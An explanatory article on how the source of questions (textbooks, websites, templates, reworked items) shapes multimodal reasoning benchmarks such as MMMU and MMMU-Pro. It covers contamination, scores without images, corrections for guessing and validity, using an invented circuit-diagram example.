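# How the source of questions shapes multimodal reasoning benchmarks: textbooks, web pages and rewritten items

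## Where benchmark questions come from and what a score should mean

A multimodal reasoning benchmark is a fixed set of questions for testing whether an AI model can answer from a picture and text together. Multimodal models take both images and text as input. Most of them combine a language model, first trained on very large amounts of text, with a component that converts images into a form the language model can process. Developers run a model through the benchmark and publish the percentage of questions it answers correctly. People use these percentages to rank models and, more ambitiously, as evidence that a model can read charts or reason about diagrams.

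Some benchmark authors copy questions from textbooks, courses and websites, some rework existing questions, some generate thousands from a template, and some write new ones. That choice affects how hard the questions are and whether they could have appeared in a model's training data, and therefore what a score means.

In an invented example, a picture shows a 12-volt battery wired to two resistors in parallel, labelled 6 ohms and 3 ohms. The battery's voltage is given only in the text, and the question is how much current the battery delivers: (A) 1.3 amperes, (B) 2, (C) 4 or (D) 6. To work out the answer, a model has to identify that the resistors are in parallel, not in series, read their labels, and apply Ohm's law. The current is 12/6 = 2 amperes through one branch and 12/3 = 4 through the other, for a total of 6, which is option D. Test designers call the picture, wording, options and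 correct answer together an item.

A sharp reader can pick D without seeing the picture, because the options include 2, 4 and 6, and 2 + 4 = 6 is the sum that parallel branches produce. This is a shortcut, a way to reach the right answer without using the ability the item is meant to test.

### Item sources

Each item source brings some things ready-made and leaves others for the benchmark's authors to worry about.

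| Item source | What it brings | What it costs or risks |
|---|---|---|
| Textbook or course | An answer key, and review by teachers who have used the question | Copies in scans, lecture notes and solution sites; wording that assumes the reader knows the chapter |
| Exam or competition | An answer key, careful review, sometimes records of how people did | Public discussion of the answers soon after the sitting |
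| Website | Many questions for little money | Uneven answer keys, on pages that also feed training data |
| Earlier dataset | A ready format and old scores to compare with | The old dataset's errors and its whole history of exposure |
| Template: a fixed question pattern, filled from data about an image or scene | Exact answers, in any quantity | Repetitive wording and lopsided answers |
| Annotator who reworks or writes items | Control over wording and picture, and at first no exact copies online | Pay, time, and a second person to check the key |

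Most benchmarks draw their questions from more than one source. *MMMU* (Yue, Ni and colleagues, 2023) lists textbooks, the internet and annotators as sources for its college-level questions. For *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025), 29 expert reviewers examined 445 benchmarks for language models, including ones with images, and found that only 33.6% relied on a single source. New handwritten items appeared in 43.3% of the benchmarks, items from earlier benchmarks in 42.6%, human exams and other existing material in 38.2%, and items generated by language models in 31.2%. A headline score is therefore usually an average over several sources, and it can't be broken down by source unless the benchmark's creators label every item with its origin.

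### Difficulty

The difficulty of a question depends on who or what is answering it, so people and models can find different questions hard. Most people can't recall the boiling point of an obscure compound, but few language models have trouble with it. The reverse may well be true of following one wire through a tangle of crossing wires.

Benchmark authors measure difficulty by human judgement or by model performance, often without noting the difference. Yue and colleagues sorted their items into levels by their own judgement. *Are We on the Right Way for Evaluating Large Vision-Language Models?* (2024) introduced the MMStar benchmark and counted how many of 16 multimodal models answered each candidate item correctly. It labelled an item "easy" if at least 12 did and "tough" if at most 3 did. These labels become outdated quickly because they reflect which items the models of early 2024 got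 wrong. Measuring difficulty this way also tempts benchmark authors to keep the items that models fail, a selection effect that lowers scores even though the items themselves are unchanged.

### Four ways for an item to leak

Contamination is the presence of test items, or close copies of them, in a model's training data. Memorisation is answering from a stored copy instead of working the answer out. Contamination makes memorisation possible but does not guarantee it, because a model may retain nothing usable from an item that appears only once in its training data.

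Contamination is harder to define for multimodal items than for plain text because parts of an item can leak separately. *Both Text and Images Leaked!* (Song, Lai and colleagues, 2024) represents an item as a triple $(x, i, y)$ of text, image and answer. It calls contamination "unimodal" when $x$, with or without $y$, appears in the text that trained the language model, and "cross-modal" when $x$ and $i$ appear together, with or without $y$, in the later image-and-text training data.

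Suppose a student typed the circuit question into a homework forum, without the diagram, and somebody replied "6 amperes". The language model may have been trained on that thread before it was connected to an image component, and the multimodal model can then answer without the picture. Newer training has not fixed this text-only leak. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) reports that, across 20 benchmarks, some base models (models not yet tuned to follow instructions) reproduce complete test questions and reference answers that were absent from their input.

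The diagram might also appear without its question, for example in an online encyclopedia under the caption "resistors in parallel". *Dynamic Multimodal Evaluation with Flexible Complexity by Vision-Language Bootstrapping* (2024) treats this as a kind of contamination. It compared three popular benchmarks with three public training sets, and in the worst pairing 84.46% of a benchmark's images had a near match in the training set. The highest figure fell to 33.13% when a match also required the training caption to reveal the answer. The DatologyAI Team (2026), in *20/20 Vision Language Models*, rejects the image-only category outright because it considers the same picture with a different question legitimate training material. That seems right for the circuit, where the caption would help a little with the wiring but not with the arithmetic. It is less clearly right when the question only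 asks what the picture shows, because the caption may then be the answer.

Everyone agrees that a test item is contaminated if its picture, question and answer appear together in the training data, for example as a scanned textbook page with its solution. The DatologyAI filter removes a training example only if its image and its text both closely match a test item. A match on text alone is not enough, because a question like "What is the title of this chart?" accompanies thousands of unrelated charts. When checked against 62 evaluations, the filter removed 0.19% of the training corpus. It works only on the image-and-text stage of training, and the team acknowledges that it cannot remove what the language model memorised earlier, such as a question and answer from a homework forum.

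The remaining kind of leak can occur even when no test item is copied. If the process that made the test also makes training data, a model can learn patterns in the questions and answers it produces. Brown, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmark Designers Should "Train on the Test Set"*, showed this with VSI-Bench, a set of template items about videos of indoor scenes. More than half of its counting questions, for example, have the answer 2. They generated 10,000 training questions from the same templates but different scenes and trained an open model, LLaVA-Video-7B, on them. Its VSI-Bench score rose by 20.4 points with the video and by 18.8 points without it, from 25.9 to 44.7, so most of the gain did not depend on seeing the video.

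In a starker case from medicine, Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026, *Mirage*) trained a small text-only language model on the public training questions of a chest X-ray benchmark, with the X-rays removed. On the held-out test, it beat every frontier multimodal model they tried, and radiologists by more than 10% on average. "Leak" may be the wrong word, since benchmark authors publish training questions for people to train on, but the effect on what the score means is much the same.

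### Scores without the picture, and the correction for guessing

The obvious way to check whether a model uses the images is to run the test again without them. Accuracy without images is the blind score, and accuracy with images minus the blind score is the vision-blind gap. Neither number directly measures how much the model uses the images, because a model can answer some multiple-choice questions correctly by guessing.

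Suppose a model takes a test of 100 items with four options each. It can answer 30 from the text alone and another 30 by using the image, and it guesses the other 40. On average it gets 10 of those guesses right, so it scores 70. Without images, it can still answer the first 30 but has to guess the other 70, and it gets 17.5 of them right on average, for a blind score of 47.5. The vision-blind gap is only 22.5, although the model used the image on 30 items, because it guesses 7.5 of those 30 correctly without the image. Each item that used the image therefore adds 0.75 points to the gap, so dividing 22.5 by 0.75 recovers the 30.

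In general, let $t$ be the share of items known from the text, $v$ the share worked out from the image and $k$ the number of options. The score with images $S$, the blind score $B$ and the gap are then

$$S = t + v + \frac{1-t-v}{k}, \qquad B = t + \frac{1-t}{k}, \qquad S - B = v\left(1 - \frac{1}{k}\right).$$

This calculation assumes that guesses spread evenly over the options and that the model has not memorised any images. If the model can always rule out one absurd option, it guesses right a third of the time, the gap shrinks to 20, and the same division gives about 27 items instead of 30. If the model recognises the circuit diagram and recalls "D", it can't do so once the diagram is removed, so the calculation counts the item among the 30 as if the model had worked it out.

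The correction matters in practice. Ye, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Same Reward, Different Skills*, subtract the chance level $c$ from both scores before dividing one by the other:

$$\rho = \frac{B - c}{S - c}.$$

For the 100 items this gives (47.5 − 25)/(70 − 25) = 0.5, which is correct, because the text alone was enough for half of the items the model could answer. The uncorrected ratio, 47.5/70, is 0.68. When Ye and colleagues tested a small open model on BLINK, a benchmark of visual perception, and on the multiple-choice part of MathVerse, a mathematics benchmark, the uncorrected ratios were nearly identical at 0.83 and 0.85. The corrected ratios, 0.27 and 0.66, show that the model needed the pictures far more on BLINK.

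In the most quoted recent result, Asadi and colleagues found that four frontier models of late 2025, including GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3 Pro, kept on average 70–80% of their scores on six benchmarks when the images or video frames were removed. These are raw ratios, not corrected for guessing. A model that scores 70% on four-option questions with the pictures and only guesses without them would keep about 36% of its score. The finding is still striking, but some of the 70–80% comes from guessing rather than real knowledge.

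Blind scores also depend on whether a model will answer without an image and on how the prompt is worded. Degtiarev, Gromova and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing VLM Benchmarks from Existing Evaluation Runs*, ran three models on MMStar with and without images. In the blind run, gpt-5-nano gave no readable answer to 67.5% of the items, compared with 1.1% for the model that answered most often. If refusals count as wrong answers, a model that often refuses looks as if it depends heavily on images. Asadi and colleagues found that GPT-5.1 did better when they left the image out without comment than when they told it the image was missing and asked it to guess.

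Refusals also make blind scores an unreliable measure of leakage. *Are We on the Right Way for Evaluating Large Vision-Language Models?* subtracts the score of the underlying language model from the blind score of the multimodal model built on it, and treats any excess as leakage during multimodal training. Its main example is Sphinx-X-MoE, which scored 43.6% blind on MMMU, against 25.7% for its language model. But the paper also reports that the language model scored 35.1% when given two example questions to imitate, so about half of the 17.9-point gap looks like a difference in willingness to answer in the expected format.

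Averages can also mislead because equal scores with and without the image may mean that models failed both times, rather than that they could answer from the text. Degtiarev and colleagues compared the two runs item by item and found that their three models did exactly as well without the image as with it on 303 of MMStar's 1,500 items. All three models were wrong both times on 164 of those items, and all three answered correctly without the image on only 26.

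### Comparing one source with another

Suppose a model scores 60 on a benchmark's textbook items and 75 on its web items. The textbook items may be university physics questions with line drawings and numerical answers, while the web items may be school geography questions with photographs and four options. Because subject, level, answer format and image type can all vary with the source, a reader cannot tell from the averages alone whether textbook questions are harder or the model has memorised web content. Statistical adjustment helps only with recorded differences.

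A paired comparison works better, with the same models answering an original item and a version with one deliberate change. Suppose the 3-ohm resistor in the circuit is relabeled as 6 ohms and the text stays the same. Each branch now carries 2 amperes, and the right answer moves from D to C. A model that recites "D" from memory or relies on the pattern in the options fails the new version. Ye and colleagues build pairs of coordinate plots this way, moving one point while keeping the question the same, and give credit only if the model gets both versions right. A model that ignores the picture and always picks its most likely answer gives the same answer twice, so it scores zero without any correction for guessing.

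Even so, the two circuits are not equally hard, because equal resistors are a special case that many students do in their heads. Larger changes make this problem worse. *DatBench* (2026), also from DatologyAI, took AI2D, a set of school science diagrams, removed the answer options and had 27 models write their answers out. Average accuracy fell from 77.56% to 40.53%. Guessing explains little of the drop, because by the arithmetic above, a model that scores 77.56% on four-option items knows about 70% of them. The other 30 points must have another cause, perhaps that the options reveal what kind of answer is wanted, or that free text is marked strictly. The whole drop could have happened without any model having memorised an item. A drop between an original and its reworked version is therefore evidence of memorisation only if something else shows that the new version is no harder, for example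 if people, or models whose training ended before the original appeared, do equally well on both.

### Validity

Even when a model has earned its score, we still need to ask what the score is evidence for. Validity is how far a score supports the claim made from it. Psychologists have argued about it since the 1950s because they cannot directly measure traits such as intelligence or anxiety. They call such a trait a construct, and a test's validity as a measure of it construct validity. Bean and colleagues apply the idea to AI benchmarks by dividing a benchmark into a phenomenon ("multi-step mathematical reasoning"), a task (school word problems) and a metric (the share of exact matches). A claim about the phenomenon depends on how well supported the links between the three are. Of the 445 benchmarks they reviewed, 53.4% offered at least some evidence for those links.

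Some of that evidence can come from other tests. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) gives the example of mathematics. If several benchmarks all measure mathematical reasoning, models' scores on them should correlate with each other (convergent validity), and do so more strongly than with scores on tests of a different ability (discriminant validity). The second condition is harder for multimodal benchmarks to meet, because a diagram benchmark whose scores merely track those of text-only tests may be measuring the language model's ability.

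The source of benchmark questions affects what a score means even when no questions have leaked. Bean and colleagues give the example of AIME, an American mathematics competition that bans calculators. Its problem writers choose numbers that a person can handle on paper, so a good score on AIME items does not predict performance on problems with large numbers. Textbook writers also choose convenient numbers, to make the work easier for students. The resistors in the circuit item are 6 and 3 ohms because both divide evenly into 12. A model could answer a whole chapter of such items correctly without showing how well it would handle a 4.7-ohm resistor and a battery that has dropped to 11.3 volts.

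## Questions taken from textbooks, websites and courses: MMMU

MMMU (Massive Multi-discipline Multimodal Understanding and Reasoning) is the best-known multimodal benchmark made from teaching material. Its 11,550 items range from spotting a wrongly written interval in sheet music to finding a voltage in a transistor circuit. Yue and colleagues released it in late 2023 to track progress towards "Expert AGI", an AI system that performs at least as well as the top tenth of skilled adults on a broad range of tasks. They chose college exams because universities design them for adults who have specialised in a subject. They argued that a system at that level should score highly on MMMU, but cautioned that a high score would not prove a system had reached it.

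### Collecting the questions

The team first went through the common university majors and kept those that regularly use pictures to convey information. This excluded law and linguistics and left 30 subjects in six broad areas.

More than 50 university students, including some of the authors, then searched textbooks, lecture materials, quizzes and free online resources for questions in their own subjects, and wrote new ones where necessary. An annotation protocol in the paper's appendix required every question to be in English, at college level and unambiguous, with at least one image and a short answer or a set of options. The students also had to use a variety of sources and avoid any that prohibited copying.

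This produced about 13,000 candidate questions. To find duplicates, the authors compared the questions' wording and source web addresses, then checked suspicious cases by hand. Co-authors corrected typing and formatting errors. The authors then sorted the questions into four levels of difficulty and removed the "very easy" ones, about 10% of the total. Of the 11,550 left, 94% are multiple-choice. The authors set aside 150 as examples to include in prompts, 900 for validation (quick checks during development) and 10,500 for the test set.

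A model probably scores a little lower on MMMU than it would on an unfiltered sample from the same books, because the authors removed the very easy items. They used their own judgement of difficulty rather than model errors, so the filter did not target any particular model. Their judgement also predicted model performance fairly well. GPT-4V, OpenAI's image-reading version of GPT-4, scored 76.1% on the easy items, 55.6% on the medium ones and 31.2% on the hard ones.

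Under the protocol, each item has its own file, with fields for the question type, wording, options, answer, difficulty and explanation, but not for the source. The students must have recorded web addresses for at least some items, because the duplicate check relied on them, but without a source label nobody can calculate separate scores for textbook, web and student-written items. The student-written items would have made a useful comparison group because they had no exact copies online before MMMU came out. An unusually high blind score on the other items would then have been a possible sign of memorisation. Searching the web for each item's wording today would not reliably identify its source, because the search would also find copies of MMMU.

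### What hiding the answers can prevent

To reduce the risk of contamination, the team advised the students to prefer questions whose answers were not immediately available, such as those with solutions in a separate document or at the back of the book.

Suppose the circuit question from the previous section is problem 17 in chapter 4 of a physics textbook, and the solutions start on page 600. The question appears in chapter 4 without its answer, and page 600 lists "4.17: 6 A" in a long column of similar entries. To recall the answer from the book alone, a model trained on it would have to connect two passages hundreds of pages apart. The rule should therefore reduce the number of items that appear right next to their answers in training data, where they are probably easiest to memorise.

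The rule does not prevent the question or the diagram from leaking without the answer, which Song and colleagues also count as contamination. Nor can it stop other people from publishing solutions. The more widely a textbook is used, the more likely it is that students have worked through its problems on homework forums, and an annotator who checks only the book will not notice. The rule was also only advice, and the paper does not report how many items follow it. About 18% of the items come with an explanation of the answer, so the annotator may well have had a worked solution to hand for some of those.

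Developers need the answers to the 900 validation items to score their models, so the team published them along with the questions. This undid the precaution for those items, since the answers were now available with the questions wherever the textbook had put its solutions.

The appendix also argues for the rule on the grounds that questions whose answers are not printed beside them better test whether a model can combine information from diverse sources. This doesn't follow, because the model doesn't have the book during the test, and printing the solution at the back doesn't make a circuit harder to analyse.

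### From 56% to saturation

When MMMU was released, GPT-4V scored 55.7% on the test set and the text-only GPT-4 scored 33.8%. The best open models that accepted images scored about 34%, no better than text-only GPT-4. These scores are now out of date, but the breakdown by subject is still useful because it shows how much the need for an image varies between questions.

| Test items | Random guessing | GPT-4, text only | GPT-4V, with images |
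|---|---|---|---|
| All 10,500 | 23.9% | 33.8% | 55.7% |
| Literature (112) | 24.1% | 82.1% | 89.3% |
| Accounting (380) | 30.0% | 29.7% | 69.7% |
| Mathematics (505) | 22.2% | 27.7% | 45.0% |
| Electronics (256) | 10.5% | 17.2% | 27.0% |

After subtracting the guessing rate from both scores, text-only GPT-4 reached 31% of GPT-4V's score overall, 89% in literature and 0% in accounting. GPT-4 and GPT-4V are different models, so this is not a true blind test. Refusals are less of a problem than in some of the blind tests described earlier, because MMMU's scoring software picks an option at random when it finds no valid answer to a multiple-choice question. Even allowing for the difference between the models, literature and accounting items clearly test different things, although both come from college teaching material. The numbers in accounting questions are probably in a picture of a table,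 so a model without the picture cannot do the calculation.

For a human comparison, Yue and colleagues recruited 90 final-year college students, three for each subject, to answer the 900 validation items. They call the students experts and report scores of 76.2% for the worst, 82.6% for the middle and 88.6% for the best. The students could consult their textbooks but not search the internet. Since many of the items came from textbooks, some students may have consulted the relevant chapter while answering.

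The best models have now passed that range. On the leaderboard in Vals AI's *MMMU Pro* (2026), Claude Fable 5.1 led with 90.64% on 1 September 2026, and six models were above 88.6%. Vals AI, which runs independent tests of AI models, has since archived the benchmark and stopped testing new models on it because scores have saturated, meaning the leading models score too close to each other and to the maximum for the test to separate them.

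The comparison with people is inexact because Vals AI tested the models on about 1,700 four-option items from the reworked benchmark that Yue, Zheng and colleagues (2024) presented in *MMMU-Pro*, while the students answered items from the original. The reworked set is unlikely to be easier, so the difference probably doesn't make the models look better relative to the students.

Leaderboard scores can misrepresent a model's ability. Qwen 3.5 Plus is last with 22.77%, below the 25% expected from guessing, yet the smaller Qwen 3.5 Flash scored 81.91% and its successor, Qwen 3.6 Plus, scored 84.16%. The most likely explanation is a technical fault, such as answers in a format that the scoring software could not read or responses that reached the length limit.

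### Publishing the test answers

For more than two years, the only way to get a score on the 10,500 test items was to submit a model's answers to an online server. On 12 February 2026 the MMMU team published the answers and explanations, and announced this in the project's code repository, MMMU-Benchmark's *MMMU Benchmark*. (An older sentence on the same page still says they are withheld.)

Anyone can now score a model on the full test set locally and see which items it got wrong. Researchers can look for mistakes in the answer key, which matter more as scores approach the maximum. They can also compare a model's results with and without images item by item, on more than ten times as many items as before.

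The drawback is that any model trained after February 2026 may have seen the answers. The team put them in a separate file, which reveals little without the questions. But researchers have to match the answers to the questions to score a model, and if they put the combined file online, it becomes the kind of training data that the original rule was meant to avoid.

The release did not cause the saturation. Gemini 3 Pro, which dates from November 2025, before the release, scored 87.51% on Vals AI's test, only about three points below the leader of September 2026. Earlier leaks may have contributed to that score.

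### University problems without answer options

Gao, Yang and colleagues (2026) found in *Classroom Final Exam* that university course material is still difficult for AI models. Their benchmark, CFE-Bench, consists of homework and exam problems from public course webpages, mostly in physics, mathematics and engineering. University instructors wrote the problems and have used them repeatedly in class. The team left out multiple-choice and yes/no questions, and 17 reviewers with graduate degrees spent 945 hours checking and revising the rest.

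Among the problems with pictures, the team dropped any that could be solved without the image and any whose intermediate steps a model could all answer without it. This left 144 multimodal items, alongside 305 that are text only. The filtering makes the benchmark a better test of using images, but it also means that the 144 items can't be used to estimate how often course problems need their pictures.

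Three Gemini models tied for first place on the multimodal items with 48.61%, or 70 of 144. With so few items, the standard error is about 4 points, so GPT-5.2's 43.75% is not clearly worse. The best score on the text-only items was 64.92%, by Gemini 3.1 Pro. This 16-point difference may not be due to the images, because the two sets contain different problems. Mathematics makes up about a third of the text-only set but only a twelfth of the multimodal set, which has more engineering. The difference also varies widely between models. Qwen3.5-397B scored 48.52% on the text-only items and 45.14% on the multimodal items.

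Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 88.21% on Vals AI's version of MMMU and 48.61% on CFE-Bench's multimodal items, although both draw on university teaching material. One reason for the gap is the answer format. A CFE-Bench problem may ask for several quantities, and an answer counts as correct only if all of them are right. CFE-Bench also gives no options to choose from, which can lower scores a great deal, as in the *DatBench* test.

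Another reason is length, which can make a problem hard for a model even when no single step is. The reference solutions to the multimodal problems average nearly 12 steps. Gao and colleagues took problems that Gemini 3 Flash had failed, gave it part of the correct solution and asked for the next step. It usually got 80–90% of these steps right. If each step in a 12-step solution had an independent 90% chance of being right, the model would get the whole solution right only 28% of the time.

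CFE-Bench also shows that a benchmark can be hard even when its problems are public. The problems were on open webpages, and years of reuse have probably spread copies of some of them, yet models still fail more than half of the multimodal ones. Some of the correct answers may come from memory, but it's impossible to tell how many from the scores alone.

### Primary-school exams as printed

*Visual Reasoning Benchmark* (Huti, Mackintosh and colleagues, 2026) uses primary-school questions, in contrast to MMMU's college-level ones. Its 701 multiple-choice puzzles come from two exams for children finishing primary school: a Zambian aptitude test and the entrance exam for a network of Indian state boarding schools. Specialist knowledge does not help with these puzzles, in which children continue a pattern, find the odd one out or work out what a folded and punched sheet of paper looks like when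 unfolded.

The team cut the puzzles out of the exam PDFs and removed a few irrelevant instructions, such as how to fill in the answer booklet. It kept the faded lines and photocopying marks because a teacher who photographs a worksheet for a chatbot will send those too. Three adults answered every puzzle, and the team kept a puzzle if at least two of them agreed. All three agreed on 658 of the 701.

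In January 2026, the best of 45 models, Gemini 3 Flash, scored 78%, and many others scored close to the 25% expected from guessing. Huti and colleagues estimate that a model needs to score 94%, the share of items on which all three adults agreed, to be useful in a classroom. That figure somewhat overstates the adults' agreement, because the team had discarded 34 questions on which they reached no majority. Including those questions lowers full agreement to about 90%, still well above the best model's score.

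Average accuracy fell from 38% on clean items to about 30% on those with clearly visible printing flaws, and the best models' accuracy fell the most. Huti and colleagues take this as a sign that strong models rely on matching fine visual detail and don't grasp the structure of a figure. But the accuracy of a model that is already guessing can hardly fall further, so the strong models would show the largest drops under almost any explanation. The flawed items may also be harder puzzles, even without the flaws. Testing the same models on the clean puzzles and on bad photocopies of them would settle this.

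Unlike the MMMU team, Huti and colleagues keep their images and answer key private and work directly with developers who want to test a model. This prevents the collection from leaking, but it doesn't stop the original exam papers from leaking. Leaked text is less of a worry here than for MMMU, because an instruction such as "choose the figure that completes the pattern" fits many puzzles and gives no clue to the answer, so a model would have to remember the picture.

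### Valid for students, valid for models

Gao and colleagues argue that classroom use makes questions more trustworthy, because years of teaching and grading expose errors that newly written questions still contain. This is a good argument for the quality of the questions, since a problem whose marks students have disputed for five years probably has a correct answer key and clear wording. The benefit carries over to models, because a wrong answer key makes scores inaccurate for models as well as students.

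A correct answer is weaker evidence of ability in a model than in a student. A lecturer who sets the two-resistor problem assumes that the students can see which wire goes where and haven't read thousands of solved circuit problems. Students who solve it can probably analyse other simple circuits. A model may have solved it because it resembled a solved example, or may misread the wires in the next diagram.

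Some of what people find hard is also hard for models. Models did worst on the folding puzzles in Huti and colleagues' benchmark and relatively well at counting and judging size, and studies of children have found a similar pattern. In *Estimating Exam Item Difficulty with LLMs*, Brant, Kühn and Pang (2026) had ten language models estimate the difficulty of 1,031 questions from Brazil's national school-leaving exam, for which the authorities publish difficulty ratings based on students' answers. The best models ranked the questions moderately well, but models consistently underestimated how hard the questions were for students, and their estimates were worse for questions with images. This evidence is indirect, because the models weren't answering the questions and received written descriptions of the images. Still, it is a reason not to assume that a model can easily tell how hard a question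 is for students.

How much this matters depends on the claim. A teacher who wants to know whether a model can produce an answer key for next year's Zambian aptitude test doesn't need to know whether it solves the puzzles as a child would. A score of 78% on past papers is fairly direct evidence that it would get more than one in five wrong. The claim that a model reasons about space as well as an eleven-year-old needs more support, starting with eleven-year-olds' scores on the same 701 puzzles, which Huti and colleagues do not report.

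## The same exam questions reworked: MMMU-Pro and MMEvalPro

MMMU-Pro and MMEvalPro both try to repair MMMU without replacing its questions. MMMU-Pro, released by the MMMU team in September 2024, removes some items and changes the options and presentation of the rest. MMEvalPro keeps items from MMMU and two other benchmarks unchanged and adds two new questions to each item. Scores fell sharply on both. Because both start from existing items, they allow some paired comparisons, which make it easier to work out why the scores fell.

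### Removing questions that don't need the picture

One MMMU item shows a cartoon about the Grange, a nineteenth-century American farmers' organisation. The question is which group supported it most strongly, and the text-only model Llama 3 70B answered "Western farmers" from historical knowledge. Another item shows a virus infecting a bacterium, with the five stages marked A to E, and the task is to match each letter to its stage. A person would need the diagram to answer. Llama 3 70B's response included a note that it couldn't see an image, but it still chose the correct option, which lists the stages in their natural order. An illustrator would probably letter them in that order.

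To find such items, Yue and colleagues gave MMMU's questions without the images to four open text-only models: Llama 3 70B, Qwen2 72B, Yi-1.5 34B and Mixtral 8×22B. Each model answered each question ten times, and had to choose an answer even if it responded that it needed the image. The team counted a question as answerable by a model if the model got it right more than five times, and removed questions that at least three of the four models could answer. They then drew 1,800 of the remaining questions at random, 60 per subject.

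The ten attempts and the three-of-four rule prevent lucky guesses from removing many good items. A model that guesses at random among four options on each attempt has about a 2% chance of being right six or more times out of ten. The chance that at least three of four such models do so is about 3 in 100,000. Real models are less random than this, and if each model repeats its first guess every time, ten attempts are no better than one and luck alone removes about 5% of the items.

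Asadi and colleagues propose a stricter rule: remove every question that any of the models being compared answers correctly without the image. *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline* (2026) tried this rule with five models on 4,751 questions about images. It flagged 61.0% of the multiple-choice questions and 86.2% of the yes/no questions. Five models guessing at random would have flagged 69.9% and 96.9%, so most of those flags could be due to luck. The rule flagged only 17.5% of the other open-ended questions, where guessing rarely works.

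MMMU-Pro's rule has the opposite weakness. It keeps a question even if two of the four models answer it correctly all ten times, and newer models may answer other questions that the four models from 2024 could not.

The filter also lowers scores through a selection effect. It removes questions that models can answer from the text, and models usually get these right with the picture too. *VMMU* (2025), a Vietnamese multimodal benchmark, recalculated scores without the 497 of its 2,548 questions that five models had all answered correctly without images. Every model's score fell, but the ranking stayed the same. Gemini 3 Pro's score fell only from 86.33% to 84.15%.

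*VMMU* attributed 77.83% of Gemini 3 Pro's responses without images to subject knowledge and ruling out options. Of the responses that cited memory of the question, only 54.15% were correct. The paper concluded that contamination does not explain the scores without images. That conclusion is too strong, because a model can give a memorised answer and justify it with subject knowledge. This uncertainty doesn't affect MMMU-Pro's filter, which removes questions that the text-only models can answer for any reason.

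### More options, and then no text

Yue and colleagues next raised the number of options from four to ten. GPT-4o wrote new wrong options, and Claude 3.5 discarded those that were irrelevant or illogical. A human reviewer corrected the remaining options, and two more people checked the result. The reviewers also dropped 70 questions with no clear connection to their images, which left 1,730.

For the last change, annotators displayed each question with its picture and options on a simulated screen, varying the background, font and text size, and took a screenshot or photo. The model gets this single image and an instruction to answer the question in it. The official MMMU-Pro score is the average of the ten-option score and the score on these images.

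The results for GPT-4o, one of the strongest models at the time, show the effect of each change. The last column corrects for guessing.

| Version | GPT-4o's score | Random guessing | Corrected score |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMMU validation set | 69.1% | 22.1% | 60.3% |
| 1,730 filtered items, original options | 64.7% | 24.9% | 53.0% |
| Same items, up to ten options | 54.0% | 12.8% | 47.2% |
| Same items and options, as a photo or screenshot | 49.7% | 12.4% | 42.6% |

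The fall from 69.1% to 64.7% is not a paired comparison, because the questions differ. Only 577 of the 1,730 filtered questions come from MMMU's validation set, and most of the others must come from its much larger test set. The 4.4 points therefore reflect the filter, any difference in difficulty between the validation and test sets, and the lack of open-ended questions in MMMU-Pro. The later comparisons are paired, since GPT-4o answered the same 1,730 questions each time, but the prompt may differ between versions. Yue and colleagues tried one prompt that asked for an immediate answer and another that asked for step-by-step reasoning, then reported the higher score. The choice of prompt can matter a lot, as Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 42.7% on the ten-option questions when it answered immediately and 55.0% when it reasoned first.

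### How much of the fall is arithmetic

Adding options lowers scores even if a model knows exactly as much as before, because its guesses succeed less often. The earlier correction for guessing shows by how much. For a score $S$ and a chance $c$ of guessing right, the share of answers that a model knows is

$$K = \frac{S-c}{1-c}.$$

For GPT-4o with the original options, this gives (64.7 − 24.9)/(100 − 24.9), or 53.0%. With the extra options, it gives (54.0 − 12.8)/(100 − 12.8), or 47.2%. (The chance rate is 12.8% rather than 10% because some items still have fewer than ten options.) Adjusting for guessing therefore reduces the fall from 10.7 points to 5.8. If the adjusted score had stayed at 53.0%, the raw score would still have dropped from 64.7% to 59.0%, so a little over half of the raw fall comes from the lower chance of guessing correctly.

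The correction also changes which step shows the largest drop for GPT-4o. Its raw score falls most when the extra options are added, but its corrected score falls most, by 7.3 points, between the validation set and the filtered items, where the comparison is least reliable.

GPT-4o may have known equally many answers in both versions despite the remaining 5.8-point difference, because the correction assumes blind guessing. If it knew 47.2% of the answers in each version but could always rule out one of the four original options, it would score 47.2 + 52.8/3 = 64.8% on the original version, almost exactly its actual score. Ruling out one option out of ten would help it much less.

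A short list of options can also correct a model's mistakes. In the earlier circuit question, a model that misreads the 6-ohm label as 5 ohms gets 2.4 + 4 = 6.4 amperes instead of 6. Since 6.4 isn't on the list, it picks the closest option, 6, and scores a point. If 6.4 is among the extra options, the model loses that point. Yue and colleagues looked at questions that models got right with four options and wrong with ten, and found that models often chose the closest option instead of reaching a definite answer. Extra options can also spoil the shortcut of noticing that 2 + 4 = 6, because with 3, 5 and 8 on the list as well, several sums match an option.

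The correction matters most when comparing strong and weak models. LLaVA-NeXT-7B, a small open model, fell from 33.7% to 19.4% when the number of options increased. After correction, this 14.3-point drop shrank to 4.1 points, because most of the model's correct answers had been guesses. GPT-4o mini still lost 9.4 points after correction. Without the correction, LLaVA-NeXT-7B might seem to have relied on the options more than GPT-4o, which had a smaller uncorrected drop.

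Claude 3.5 Sonnet lost only 3.3 corrected points and overtook GPT-4o. One possible reason is that GPT-4o wrote the new wrong options and so produced ones it was itself likely to choose. The difference between the two models is small enough that it may also be due to chance.

The extra options reveal little about memorisation. A model that has memorised "6 amperes" from a homework forum can pick it from ten options as easily as from four. The extra options expose memorisation only if the model has memorised the answer's letter rather than its content and the correct answer now has a different letter.

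### Reading the question from a photo

Turning the question into an image cost GPT-4o another 4.3 points. The chance rate barely changed, so guessing can't explain this. The obvious suspect is poor reading of the text in the photo, and Yue and colleagues tested it by asking models to transcribe the questions. They measured accuracy as

$$1 - \frac{d(a,b)}{\max(|a|,|b|)},$$

where $d(a,b)$ is the number of single-character changes needed to turn the model's text $a$ into the original text $b$, and the lower part of the fraction is the length of the longer text. GPT-4o scored 92.3%. Asking it to write out the question before answering made almost no difference to its results (49.7% with the request and 49.4% without).

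Two open models, InternVL2-Llama3-76B and LLaVA-OneVision-72B, also transcribed text about equally well, at 88.1% and 87.8%. But InternVL2 lost 3.9 points when the questions were changed to photos, while LLaVA-OneVision lost 14. Yue and colleagues conclude that models struggle to combine text with visual information, and that reading the text is not the main difficulty.

The transcription measure can't fully support this, because it treats all characters alike. If a model reads "12 volts" as "72 volts" in a question of 150 characters, its transcription is still 99.3% accurate, but its answer will be wrong. The diagram also takes up only part of the photo, so a model that shrinks its input images may lose detail in the diagram, which the transcription test doesn't measure.

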